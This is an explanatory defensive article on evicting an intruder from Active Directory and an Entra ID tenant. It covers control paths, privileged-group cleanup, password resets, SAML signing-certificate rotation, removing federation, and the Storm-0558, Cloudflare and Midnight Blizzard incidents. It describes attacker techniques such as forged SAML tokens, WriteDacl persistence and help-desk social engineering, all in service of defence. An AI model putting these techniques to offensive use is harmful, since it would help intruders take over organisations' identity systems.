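Suppose the intruder finds an old account that once belonged to a scanner and gives it the right to change the permissions of the Domain Admins group. The account isn't in any privileged group or on any list of administrators. During the recovery it gets a new password like every other account, but it keeps that right. A year later, the intruder persuades the help desk to reset the password. The intruder can then give the account the right to add members to Domain Admins, add it to the group and control the domain again.

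Microsoft calls this right WriteDacl. A related right, GenericAll, gives full control of an object. The right to replicate the directory is at least as dangerous, because an account that has it can request every password hash from a domain controller, including the new krbtgt secret.

ANSSI calls a chain of such rights a control path. A path can run through several accounts and machines that each look harmless alone. BloodHound, a free tool that both intruders and defenders use, maps these paths.

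Active Directory regularly copies the permissions on an object called AdminSDHolder onto its most sensitive accounts and groups. If an intruder has altered AdminSDHolder, staff have to correct it before they correct groups such as Domain Admins. Otherwise, the next copy will restore the bad permissions.

The team often can't tell which permissions the intruder added. Microsoft's responders regularly find dangerous permissions that came from ordinary administrative work, often at the top of the directory, where they affect everything below. Exchange, Microsoft's mail server software, has had very broad rights over the directory for years, and those rights often remain after a company has moved its mailboxes to the cloud. The team doesn't need to find out who added a dangerous permission before removing it, because an intruder can use an administrator's mistake as easily as a deliberate backdoor.

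Some paths don't look like permissions over accounts. ANSSI points out that members of the DnsAdmins group can execute any code through the directory's DNS service, which usually runs on a domain controller. It also tells staff to remove delegation settings that let other accounts act on users' behalf on a domain controller.

Cleaning up permissions can break applications. A program that has relied on broad rights for ten years will probably stop working when it loses them, and its documentation may not list the rights it needs. If staff can't fix a program quickly, they can either leave it off or treat its server as part of the trusted core. The second option is often more practical, but each exception adds a machine that staff have to rebuild and protect.

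ANSSI reviews permissions on the pivot domain controller, before the new controllers copy the directory from it. rpeckham puts the review after recovering the domain and emptying the privileged groups, which is safe only if the network stays isolated until the review is finished.

### Emptying the privileged groups

Microsoft's responders remove every account from each privileged group except the one they are using, rather than decide which administrators are genuine. For each account they remove, they reset the password twice, disable the account, require a smart card for future interactive logins, restore the default permissions and clear the admincount marker that shows past membership.

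The team should save a list of the marked accounts first, since clearing the marker destroys evidence of temporary administrators.

Staff then create new accounts for the few people who need control of the directory, and configure these accounts so that a server can't pass on their identity to another system. They use the accounts only on Tier 0 machines. The built-in administrator account is a last resort. ANSSI recommends keeping its password in a vault and setting an alert for whenever someone uses the account.

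Emptying the groups usually also stops some software from working. Microsoft's responders often find service accounts in Domain Admins because membership was the easiest way to make a product work. Accounts for backup and monitoring tools are likely examples. Before removing these accounts, staff should list the programs that use them and determine the narrower rights each one needs. Returning a service account to the group, even temporarily, would recreate a weakness that intruders look for.

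### Resetting everyone's password

An intruder who copied the directory has a hash of every password. Some organizations still allow NTLM, an older login protocol that accepts the hash itself as proof of identity. In those organizations, the intruder can log in without working out the password, so even a very long one gives no protection.

Before anyone chooses a new password, staff should check whether any accounts have reversible encryption switched on and turn it off, which takes little time. The Australian Signals Directorate describes how intruders can switch on this setting for chosen accounts. The next time someone changes the password of such an account, the directory stores it in a form that can be turned back into plain text. An intruder who can still copy the database would then get the new password.

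The simplest reset is a script that gives every account a random password, twice. Nobody then knows their own password, including the help desk staff whom everyone else has to call. rpeckham describes three ways in which organizations handle this:

- They reset everyone at once and bring in enough help desk staff to deal with the calls.
- They go through the organization by department or location, which spreads the calls over a longer period.
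- They reset the service accounts first and the employees afterwards.

Starting with the service accounts makes sense for most organizations. These accounts often have more access than they need, their passwords rarely change, and they can't use a second factor. Changing a password can stop a program, so the owners of the main applications need to be available. Resetting by department is easier on everyone, but the intruder can keep using the passwords of departments still waiting, so it is acceptable only after staff have dealt with the administrator accounts and the dangerous permissions.

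Employees also need a clean computer first, and CISA's plan puts these resets after the rebuilding of machines.

The last problem is getting each new password to the right person. A mass reset helps an impostor because thousands of people are making the same request and the help desk is under pressure to be quick. Octo Tempest's members reportedly speak native English, so the help desk can't verify a caller's identity by voice or accent.

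rpeckham suggests a video call in which the employee shows some identification, such as a work badge. That is much better than asking for a date of birth or an employee number, which an intruder may have found in the company's files. But a badge is easy to imitate on a small screen, and the help desk may have no reliable photograph for comparison if the staff records were on the same network. Software that changes a person's face during a live call makes the check weaker still.

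For most employees, a video call with their manager present is probably enough. The manager knows the person and can ask about something that was never written down. Administrators and anyone with access to the most valuable data should collect their passwords in person, from someone who checks an official identity document. Remote workers can do this at the nearest office.

Self-service password reset saves many calls, but it relies on the phone numbers and devices that employees have already registered. Octo Tempest has registered its own devices for other people's accounts and has also taken over phone numbers. If staff turn on self-service reset before reviewing those registrations, an intruder may be able to choose the new password.

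## Taking back the cloud tenant and federated sign-in

Rebuilding the on-premises directory doesn't repair the cloud tenant, which runs on the provider's machines and has its own administrators, applications and settings. An intruder who has changed those can keep reading cloud email while staff replace every domain controller.

### How the SolarWinds intruders reached the cloud

The intruders started on company servers, often through Orion, then reached the federation server and copied its token-signing key. They used the key to forge tokens in SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a format that many cloud services accept.

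Suppose an intruder uses a company's stolen token-signing key to forge a SAML token for Maria, the email administrator. Entra ID checks the signature against the certificate it keeps for the company's domain, then issues its own token, which lets the intruder into Maria's account without her password or phone. Bienstock (2021), in *Abusing AD FS Replication*, counts theft of this key among the group's main techniques because it let them sign in as any user at any time.

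Microsoft warned in December 2020 that tokens forged with a compromised signing certificate work against any vendor's system, on premises or in the cloud, if that system trusts the certificate.

Signed in as Maria, the intruder can then set up access that doesn't depend on a user account. The company has a mail-archiving application with permission to read every mailbox. The intruder adds a second password to the application's service principal and from then on signs in as the application, which requires no second factor. Nobody is likely to report this either. Microsoft's incident responders point out that a person may notice strange activity on their own account, but an application gives no such feedback.

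Replacing the token-signing key does not remove that second password. It also does not reverse any changes the intruder made to a trusted domain, another technique that SC Media reported from Mandiant's investigation. If the tenant accepts logins from a server the intruder runs, the intruder can sign tokens with their own key instead of the company's.

Attackers can also hide in mailbox permissions. An October 2021 update to *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (Burns, McWhirt et al., 2021) describes attackers, not necessarily the SolarWinds group, using the ApplicationImpersonation role. The role gave them access to every mailbox in a tenant and was hard to detect once they had it.

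### The order of repair

CISA and Microsoft's responders list similar repairs in different orders. CISA deals with the federation and then the administrators, revokes tokens next, and reviews applications near the end. The playbook that rpeckham describes begins with emergency accounts and the federation, then covers service principals, and creates the new administrators later. The order below draws on both, and the right-hand column gives the reason for each step.

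| Step | What the intruder can still do if staff skip it |
|---|---|
| Create administrators who exist only in the cloud | Use a stolen administrator account to reverse every later repair |
| Cut or replace the federation | Forge tokens with the stolen key |
| Remove unknown federated domains | Issue tokens from a server of their own |
| Review service principals and consents | Sign in as an application |
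| Check second-factor registrations | Pass the second-factor check with their own device |
| Revoke tokens | Keep using sessions that began before the repair |

Staff have to do all of this from a computer they have built from clean sources, or the intruder may capture the new administrators' credentials as they type them.

### Administrators who exist only in the cloud

Many companies copy their administrators' accounts from the directory to the tenant so that administrators can manage both with one login. An intruder who controls the directory then controls the tenant too. Microsoft's responders have worked on many such cases. In one, the intruder broke into an internet-facing server running custom software that synchronized users between business systems. The server held the credentials of a service account with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in a tenant.

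The team therefore creates new accounts directly in Entra ID, protects them with hardware keys or a similar method, and removes the old accounts' roles. CISA adds a later check that no account from the company's own directory still has administrative rights in the cloud.

A review limited to Global Administrators would miss other powerful roles. A Domain Name Administrator can add a federated domain, an Application Administrator can create a credential for any application, and a Privileged Authentication Administrator can reset a Global Administrator's password or second factor. Microsoft's responders saw an intruder persuade a service desk employee with the last of these roles to change a Global Administrator's second-factor details. The intruder then used self-service password reset and took over the tenant.

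Microsoft's advice on emergency accounts is contradictory. rpeckham says to exempt one or two from Conditional Access, the policies that decide who may sign in and under what conditions, so that they still work if a faulty policy locks everyone else out. The responders' article on misconfigurations says that privileged accounts should never be exempt, because that would leave powerful accounts weakly protected, and it recommends phishing-resistant credentials even for emergency accounts. Exempting one emergency account and giving it a hardware key kept in a safe addresses both concerns fairly well, provided that an alert goes off whenever anyone uses the account.

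When an administrator creates an access policy, the system automatically excludes that administrator from it, according to rpeckham. A team in a hurry can therefore require strong authentication from everyone except the person who wrote the policy, whose account may be the most powerful in the company. Staff need to remove these exclusions and look for any that the intruder added.

Azure, Microsoft's service for renting servers and databases, has its own permissions. A Global Administrator can use an option called "Elevate Access" to take control of the company's Azure subscriptions, as the criminal group Octo Tempest has done. The team therefore has to review the Azure roles as well as remove the account's role in the tenant.

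### Why replacing the certificate once leaves the old one working

If the company keeps its federation, it has to replace the token-signing key and its certificate. The method administrators routinely use for this is wrong after a theft.

In an ordinary rotation, the federation server creates a new secondary certificate and promotes it to primary after five days. The old certificate stays valid for a while so that applications that rely on it have time to update, but the intruder can also keep using it during this grace period. Microsoft gives a longer procedure that removes the grace period. In the table, A is the stolen certificate, and B and C are new.

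| What staff do | Certificates on the federation server | Certificates Entra ID accepts | Token forged with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | A | A | Works |
| Ordinary rotation only | B and A | B and A | Works |
| Emergency step 1: replace A at once, using the "urgent" option | B | A | Works |
| Emergency step 2: create a second new certificate | B and C | A | Works |
| Emergency step 3: send both new certificates to Entra ID | B and C | B and C | Fails |

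The federation server stops using A at the first emergency step, but Entra ID accepts it until the third, so a team that checks only its own server could easily think it had finished. The purpose of certificate C is probably to make the update overwrite every place in the cloud record where A might remain, though Microsoft says only that a different method may leave the old certificate able to authenticate users. Staff should note A's fingerprint before they start and confirm at the end that Entra ID no longer lists it. The update command takes one domain at a time, so a company with several federated domains must run it once for each.

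Five days later, the server automatically promotes C to primary. Any application that trusts only B will then reject everyone's login. Microsoft suggests planning for this or switching off automatic rotation.

The procedure also covers only Entra ID. A payroll service that accepts tokens straight from the federation server has its own copy of certificate A and will keep accepting forged tokens until somebody removes that copy. Staff can find the applications they need to update in CISA's inventory of everything that relies on each identity provider.

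Microsoft says to rotate the key only after the team has regained control of the company's own network and blocked the intruder's access to the new key. Securing the federation server may not be enough to block that access. Bienstock describes stealing the server's secrets over the network by abusing the process that federation servers use to copy their settings to each other.

### Removing the federation instead

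Microsoft considers it safer to remove the federation trust altogether and manage identities in the cloud while the organization repairs its own network. rpeckham gives a single command that switches a domain from federated to managed. Entra ID then checks logins itself and no longer accepts the federation server's tokens.

That command is a small part of the work. Entra ID now needs a password for every employee. If the company already copies password hashes to the cloud, Entra ID has them, but the intruder took the same hashes from the directory. If the company also cuts synchronization, as CISA's plan does, administrators have to update the tenant by hand whenever someone joins or leaves, until synchronization is restored. Applications that sign people in through the federation server have to move to Entra ID, or people won't be able to log in to them.

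| Option | What has to be true first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the certificate | Staff control the directory and the federation server | Every other application that trusts the server needs the new certificate |
| Replace the federation servers and their key | The same | A new installation, and reconnecting every application |
| Remove the federation | Staff have a clean administrator account in the tenant | New passwords for employees, and moving the applications that used the server |

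Removing the federation is the only option that can be carried out on the first day, while the intruder is still on the company's network. I think that makes it the right choice for a company whose email is still leaking, at least as a temporary measure. Rotation makes more sense when the directory is already clean and the company has dozens of applications it can't move quickly. In both cases, applications outside Entra ID have to stop trusting the old certificate.

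Microsoft prefers replacing the federation server with a cloud service that it sells, so it has a commercial interest in that preference. CISA has no such interest and also recommends avoiding federated environments whenever possible.

### Federated domains nobody recognizes

Octo Tempest used its own federated domain to impersonate anyone in a victim's tenant, including people with a second factor. The SolarWinds intruders sometimes registered a server under a name nearly identical to the real one, so reading through a list of domains may not be enough to find a malicious one.

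Staff should export the settings of every domain, including the company's genuine ones, and compare the server address and certificates with the company's records. A genuine domain can hold more than one certificate, and an intruder may have added one. The audit log records changes to a domain's login method as "Set domain authentication". Staff must account for every such entry, and if they can't, they must switch the domain back to managed authentication.

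### Applications and the access people have given them

A large tenant can have thousands of service principals, most of them harmless. Microsoft suggests starting with those that can change privileged users, read or send everyone's email, open all files, or add other service principals.

For each of these, staff first check the credentials, both on the service principal and on the application's own registration. Deleting all of them and issuing new ones is usually quicker and safer than working out which are genuine, much as responders empty the directory's privileged groups instead of judging each member. The new secrets shouldn't go into a store that the intruder has read. Octo Tempest is known to target Azure Key Vaults, where many companies keep these secrets.

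The review also covers consents, which record what data users or administrators have allowed an application to reach. Some applications belong to other companies that hold the credentials, so the customer can't change those credentials but can withdraw its consent. An application that requested permission to read all mail often needs only one mailbox, so the review may also reduce the permissions of legitimate software.

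Partner access also needs review. A service provider's employee may have an account in the provider's tenant that can act in the customer's tenant, and resetting the customer's passwords doesn't affect that account. CISA includes these relationships in its review.

### Second factors, mailboxes and old sessions

Because Octo Tempest registers its own devices as second factors, rpeckham advises reviewing every registration made during the suspected intrusion and preparing to register the affected people again. CISA advises removing suspicious devices much earlier, before rebuilding any machines. If an intruder is active in the tenant, CISA's timing seems better for administrators' devices, and other people's can wait for the full review. Staff also have to check for mailbox rules that forward messages and for delegates with access to other people's mail, because both can keep working after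 staff reset the affected logins.

Revoking tokens ends the sessions that the intruder already has. Entra ID gives a signed-in program a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without another login. A refresh token that the intruder obtained with a forged SAML token still works after the certificate is replaced. Revocation also signs everyone out of their phones and webmail. Access tokens already issued can still work for about an hour in many applications.

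Revoking users' tokens doesn't stop an application that has its own password, because it can sign in again. This is a weakness in CISA's sequence, which puts token revocation before the application review. Between those two steps, an intruder who still controls a service principal with the right to assign roles could create a new administrator. Revocation takes little effort, so it can be done twice, once when the new administrators take over and again after the last review.

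### When to give up on a tenant

Repair is a better option for a cloud tenant than for a directory on the company's own network, where an intruder may have altered the domain controllers or taken keys that nobody can replace. Either can be a good reason to start again. A tenant has fewer of these problems because the customer doesn't run the servers, and even a Global Administrator can't copy the keys Entra ID uses to sign its own tokens. Most of what an intruder leaves behind is settings, which an administrator can list, although the lists are long and spread across many places.

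In guidance from the SolarWinds period, CISA told agencies to disconnect the existing tenant from the directory and repair it, and Microsoft described how to take back control of it. Neither document names a victim that replaced its production tenant. Alex Weinert, Microsoft's head of identity security, said in Practical 365's *Storm-0558 & Microsoft's Alex Weinert* that the SolarWinds repairs had to go customer by customer, which also suggests work on existing tenants. Some victim may still have moved to a new tenant. Neither document was meant to record what individual victims did, and GAO's audit doesn't describe how agencies departed from CISA's steps.

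Microsoft recommends creating a small, separate tenant during an incident so that responders can write to each other and share files without the intruder seeing. Only key staff and outside responders get accounts, and nobody should mention the new tenant in the old email system. Readers sometimes take this as advice to replace the production tenant, but that tenant keeps running, and responders can close theirs when the incident is over.

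Moving a whole company is a different kind of project. Mail and files can move, with effort. Much of the rest can't, or loses something on the way:

- A domain name can belong to only one tenant at a time. The company has to release its email domain from the old tenant before the new one can use it, and mail may go astray in between.
- Users, groups and applications get new identifiers, so permissions that refer to the old ones stop working.
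- Employees have to register their second factors and passkeys again, and computers have to leave the old tenant and join the new one.
- Azure subscriptions can transfer, but staff have to assign the permissions on them again.
- Audit logs stay behind. Investigators may need them for years, so the company has to export them before it closes the old tenant.

An intrusion can also carry over to a new tenant. If staff copy the configuration across with a script, they copy the intruder's application and mailbox rules as well. If they connect it to a directory that the intruder still controls, the new tenant will soon be compromised too.

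Replacement therefore seems justified in only a few situations, such as when the intruder has largely destroyed the tenant, or when an old tenant has thousands of applications that nobody can identify, no logs from the period of the intrusion, and an intruder who is likely to return. Even then, a company could start by moving its most sensitive work to a small new tenant, much as Microsoft suggests a small new forest for a compromised directory. Microsoft says that an organization can regain control with high confidence even after an incomplete investigation, but that doing so is seriously disruptive and most organizations choose instead to fix what the investigation found.

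### What Microsoft can restore in 2026

Until this year, a tenant had a recycle bin for some deleted objects but no built-in backup of its settings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) reports that a preview of such a backup appeared on March 19. The feature is now generally available to commercial customers, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* says Microsoft raised the retention period from five days to seven. A September roadmap entry, Microsoft's *Entra ID Backup & Recovery* (2026), lists an extension to 30 days for December 2026.

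Microsoft backs up each eligible tenant once a day. An administrator can compare a backup with the tenant's current state and restore everything or only selected objects. Microsoft says nobody who signs in to the tenant can delete, change or switch off the backups, whatever their rights. Maersk's domain controllers had no such protection. A Global Administrator can still start a restore, so an intruder who regained that role might use it to bring back something staff had just removed.

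Keeping backups for seven days is short for an intrusion like SolarWinds. Once the intruder has been inside for a week, every remaining backup contains whatever they had added by the time it was made. Keeping backups for thirty days would help more against ransomware groups than against spies.

The feature also leaves out much of what this kind of repair needs. It fully covers Conditional Access policies, which intruders often weaken. But Microsoft's list of supported items, published during the preview, doesn't include application credentials, federated domain settings, administrators' roles or users' registered second-factor devices. Microsoft says the list grows over time. For users and groups that come from the company's own directory, the feature shows most changes but can't reverse them. It also can't recreate anything an intruder has permanently deleted.

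Microsoft (2026) tells customers to replace an application's secrets after a malicious change and to reapply any unsupported application settings by hand. AI agents with identities in the tenant get the same partial protection. Microsoft (2026) clarified in August that the backup treats an agent's identity as an ordinary service principal and its user account as an ordinary user.

The comparison may be more valuable than the restore, because a list of everything that changed since the day before the intrusion would save a lot of searching on the second day of an incident. To have such a list after six months, a company needs to export its configuration regularly and keep the copies outside the tenant. This is similar to Microsoft's advice to document the known good state.

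### Storm-0558, when the stolen key was Microsoft's

Every repair described so far depends on the provider's own keys being safe. In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 stole one of the keys held by Microsoft, the cloud vendor in the NIST draft's example. The key belonged to the system that signs in consumer accounts.

The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed major incidents. The board found that the intruders had read mail at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

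Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It still replaced keys in its consumer system by hand. After one replacement caused a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them entirely, and it had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

A consumer key should still not have opened a government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company began publishing its consumer and business keys in one shared location in 2018. Its mail developers started using that location in 2022. They assumed that a software library checked which kind of key had signed a token, but it checked only that the signature was valid. The board concluded that this error let the key open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

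The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day, a rule its staff had written to flag suspicious mailbox access raised several alerts, and State told Microsoft. The rule used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen credentials and took until June 26 to find that the tokens used to get in were signed with its own key.

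Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) lists what Microsoft did next. On June 26 it stopped the intruders from renewing their tokens, and on June 27 it blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in its webmail. By June 29 it had revoked every consumer signing key valid at the time and issued new ones from a better isolated system. On July 3 it blocked the tokens the intruders had already made for consumer accounts. In its timeline, the board dates Microsoft's invalidation of the key to June 24, but it dates Microsoft's discovery of how the intruders were using the key to June 26, so Microsoft's dates are more convincing.

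Weinert told Practical 365 that his team had dealt with the problem in less than 24 hours. That is fair if counted from when Microsoft understood it, but the response took eleven days from State's first report.

Customers didn't have to do anything to close the hole, and couldn't have closed it themselves. Resetting passwords, removing the federation or moving to a new tenant would have made no difference, because even a new tenant would have trusted the same key. Most victims couldn't find out on their own that they were affected, and the board says that only Microsoft could identify them.

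How the group got the key is still unexplained. In September 2023 Microsoft wrote that the key had probably left its protected system in 2021 in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. Two months later it told the board that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key. It corrected its public account only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. By then it had examined 46 hypotheses and could prove none of them. Its leading theory is still that operational errors let the key out of the protected system and that the group reached it through an engineer's account.

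The board also left open whether the group took other keys or sensitive data. Microsoft says that its business signing keys were not affected, and that the group went back to phishing as soon as the stolen key stopped working. The return to phishing is reasonable evidence that the group had nothing better, but it isn't conclusive, since a careful intruder might hold something in reserve. Replacing all the consumer keys at least makes any others taken in the same theft useless.

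A company that drops its federation server depends entirely on the provider's keys. Keeping the server gives the company its own key to worry about without removing that dependence, because Entra ID still issues its own token after accepting the company's.

When a provider's key is stolen, a customer can only detect the intrusion and limit what an intruder can read. The better logs and its own detection rule helped the State Department recognize the intrusion. An intruder who used a forged token to open a mailbox still could not have read messages that senders had encrypted with keys kept outside the provider's service.

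## Judging whether the intruder is out

Once staff have rebuilt the directory and taken back the tenant, somebody has to decide whether the intruder is gone. Even if staff search for a foothold, meaning any access the intruder still has, and find nothing, one may remain somewhere nobody looked. The decision therefore depends on the estimated chance that a foothold remains and on what the organization would lose by reconnecting too early.

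### Why nobody can observe an absence

An intruder with administrative control can delete or rewrite the logs that investigators would naturally check, as the intruder in Microsoft's 2025 public-sector case did after copying the directory.

An intruder who uses valid accounts may not need to tamper with the logs, because their activity looks like an ordinary user's. CISA says that defenders can often notice such activity only by learning how administrators normally work, and with which tools, and then looking for anything unusual. Learning what is normal can take weeks, and if the intruder was active then, the monitoring software may learn to treat their habits as normal too.

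The intruder may also wait before acting again. CISA asks organizations to keep monitoring for a long time after reconnection because the SolarWinds group had shown "extreme patience". If malware contacts the intruder only once every three months, defenders get one chance in that time to notice it.

An intruder who can read the security staff's email could learn when the watch will end and wait until then. In August 2026 CISA published the results of a test in which its red team, specialists who attack an organization with its permission, targeted two organizations at once. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that the red team read the security staff's email at one of them to check whether anyone had noticed the attack. Defenders therefore need to keep using their separate communications channel until the watch is over.

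### What a quiet watch is worth

Suppose a team reconnects the network, watches it for a month and sees nothing suspicious. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the chance that a foothold remains. It needs three estimates:

- *p* is the chance, before the watch, that a foothold remains.
- *a* is the chance that the intruder uses an existing foothold during the watch.
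- *d* is the chance that the team detects that use.

The team catches an existing foothold with probability *ad*, so the foothold stays hidden with probability 1 − *ad*. After a quiet watch, the chance that a foothold remains is:

*p*(1 − *ad*) / (*p*(1 − *ad*) + 1 − *p*)

Among 1,000 networks in the same condition, with *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.6, a foothold remains in 300. The intruder acts in 150 of those, and the defenders detect the activity in 90. The defenders see nothing in the other 910 networks, of which 700 are clean and 210 still have a foothold. A month of watching without a detection therefore reduces the estimated chance of a foothold only from 0.30 to 210/910, or 0.23.

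| Chance of a foothold before the watch (*p*) | Chance that the intruder acts (*a*) | Chance of detection (*d*) | Chance of a foothold after a quiet watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

These inputs are illustrative, and a real team would have to guess at least *p* and *a*. The formula also assumes that a clean network produces no alerts. Real networks produce many, so a "quiet" watch here means that staff have explained every alert.

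Good monitoring does little against a patient intruder. If the intruder has only a 10% chance of acting during the watch (*a* = 0.1), a team that would detect 90% of hostile activity and sees none can lower the probability that the intruder is still inside only from 0.3 to 0.28. Rebuilding more machines to cut the starting probability *p* from 0.3 to 0.1, then keeping a mediocre watch, does about as much good as near-perfect monitoring of an intruder who is almost certain to act. An organization that can afford only one of these should usually pay for rebuilding, because it can't control when the intruder acts.

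Monitoring for longer helps less than it seems to. If each month gave an independent chance of detection at the original rate, six quiet months would reduce the estimate from 0.30 to about 0.05. But an intruder whom the monitoring misses in January will probably go undetected in June too. Suppose that 100 of the 300 footholds are on equipment that nobody monitors, and that the team detects 90% of activity on the other 200. The average detection rate is still 0.6, so the estimate after the first month is the same as before. After six months it is about 0.13, and it can never fall below 100 out of 800, or 0.125. To lower it further, the team has to monitor something new or rebuild more machines.

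A quiet week while the network is disconnected is also weak evidence that the intruder is out. A remote intruder can't send commands to an offline network, so *a* is close to zero except for programs that run on their own. Most useful monitoring can begin only after reconnection.

### Measuring the chance of detection

The chance of detection is the one input an organization can measure, and CISA's 2026 test shows how much it can vary. IntelFusions reports that the red team used the same methods against a government services body and a water operator. The water operator's staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded.

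IntelFusions says the red team then took over the whole Windows domain at both organizations, but Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that one organization stopped the attempts from going further. Both accounts could be right if CISA let the exercise continue after the water operator responded, as testers often do by agreement.

A watch at the government body would have found no intruder. Its security products raised alerts, but nobody acted on them, so *d* was effectively zero. An organization recovering from a total compromise should therefore have somebody attack it, with permission, before it treats a lack of detections as strong evidence that the intruder is out. The tests should include actions that are hard to notice, such as an administrator's account reading files it has no reason to read.

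A few tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the defenders catch six of ten simulated actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A red team that arrives after the repair also knows less about the network than an intruder who spent a year in it.

### Ranking the evidence

Monitoring provides only part of the evidence. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest. The ranking is a judgment that gives more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on the intruder doing something.

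| Evidence | What it contributes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from known-good sources | Removes footholds that nobody has found | Machines left out, and harmful permissions or data carried across |
| Comparing the directory before and after | Shows accounts, permissions and settings that somebody added | Changes older than the earlier copy, and anything outside the directory |
| Logs kept beyond the intruder's reach | Show what happened even if the intruder cleans up afterwards | Machines that send no logs, and misuse of valid accounts |
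| Decoy accounts | Reveal somebody exploring the network | An intruder who already knows which accounts to use |
| Failed use of revoked credentials | Shows that somebody still has an old secret and that it no longer works | An intruder who has a newer secret or isn't trying |
| An outside team's search | Covers the repair team's blind spots | Whatever the available records don't show |
| Firmware checks | Find altered software in routers and other devices | Malicious settings, and devices that report false results |

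Rebuilding is useful as evidence that the intruder is out only if staff record which machines they rebuilt, from what source and with which exceptions. The exceptions deserve the most attention, because the intruder may still have a foothold on a single server that staff kept to save an old application.

The team can compare the live directory with a copy of the cleaned one instead of an old backup. A weekly comparison shows any new administrator or permission, and staff should be able to match each one to an approved request.

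**Logs.** An intruder can't rewrite log entries once they've been copied to a separate system that has its own administrators and logins and doesn't allow changes to old entries. The intruder can still stop a machine from sending new ones, so a server that stops sending logs should trigger an alert. CISA similarly treated it as a bad sign when an Orion server suddenly stopped contacting the intruders.

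A decoy is an account that looks valuable but that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to log in with it is suspicious. An intruder who copied the old directory can recognize decoys created after the eviction, because they aren't in the copy. A disused account that has existed for years makes a better decoy, once staff have removed its rights and changed its password.

**Revoked credentials.** Failed logins are worth monitoring on network devices as well as domain controllers, and CISA tells agencies to watch for them after changing the devices' credentials. If someone tries a revoked password that only an administrator and the intruder knew, the intruder may be outside and trying to get back in. This is mostly good news because the password no longer works, but it doesn't show that every other route is closed.

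An outside team is less invested in the answer than the people who did the repair, and may recognize a technique it has seen used on another victim. But it usually works from the same logs as the repair team. If those logs cover only 90 days and both teams find nothing, both results apply only to that period, so the second adds less assurance than it appears to.

Firmware checks come last because they cover so little, but a telecom company should rank them much higher because the intruder may be after its routers. Besides the fingerprint comparison in its eviction steps, CISA has staff check each device's current settings and any others it could load when it restarts. A router with genuine software can still send copies of traffic to an intruder if somebody has changed its settings.

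### Cloudflare and the four credentials it missed

In 2023, an intruder returned to Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network that delivers and protects websites, using credentials the company had failed to replace. The intruder never controlled Cloudflare's whole identity system, so the incident was much smaller than a total compromise, but it is useful here because Cloudflare published exact times and numbers.

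On October 18, 2023, an intrusion at Okta, an identity provider, exposed a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Two days later, Cloudflare said it had detected the attacker and contained the incident, TechTarget reports. The company meant to replace all the exposed credentials, but Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff missed four out of thousands (one access token and three service accounts) because they mistakenly believed these were unused.

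Cloudflare's logs show that the intruder first probed its systems on November 14. A team that had watched for three weeks after October 20 would probably have seen nothing and wrongly concluded that the stolen credentials were useless.

On November 14, the intruder was denied access to two of Cloudflare's systems. About 31 hours after the probing began, the intruder used two of the forgotten credentials to enter the company's internal wiki and bug database. An alert on the failed attempts might have given the defenders a day's warning. On November 16, the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, in case staff disabled the stolen one. On November 22, they installed Sliver, a remote-control program used by both security testers and criminals.

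The alert came on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added a stolen service account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled that account 35 minutes later and found the fake employee 48 minutes after that. The intruder's last known activity was the next morning, and staff removed Sliver soon afterwards.

The chance of detection here depended heavily on what the intruder did. An automated rule caught a change to a privileged group almost immediately. But in the preceding days the intruder had opened 202 wiki pages and 36 tickets and viewed 120 code repositories, and Prince and colleagues mention no alert for any of this. A team that tests its monitoring only with easily detected actions will overestimate *d*.

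Cloudflare's second response was far broader. It replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. The intruder had tried and failed to enter a new data center in São Paulo. Cloudflare sent that data center's equipment back to the manufacturers, and their investigators found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway. The security firm CrowdStrike searched separately and found no activity that Cloudflare's staff had missed.

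Cloudflare said it replaced all its credentials in case it had overlooked something in its logs, so it no longer had to be right about which ones were in use. Its earlier mistake about that suggests that, in any re-keying, staff should delete credentials they believe are unused. If a credential turns out to be in use, a program stops working and somebody complains, which is much better than finding out when an intruder uses it.

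### Midnight Blizzard and the secrets in stolen email

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds intrusions. Microsoft detected the group in its corporate email on January 12, 2024. Microsoft says that in late November 2023 the group guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. The group then took over a test application with privileged access to the company's main environment and used it to reach the mailboxes of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. It first looked for what Microsoft knew about the group itself.

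Microsoft told investors that it had removed the group's access to the email accounts on about January 13, which may well have been true. In March, however, the company reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get in again, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. There was up to ten times as much password guessing in February as in January.

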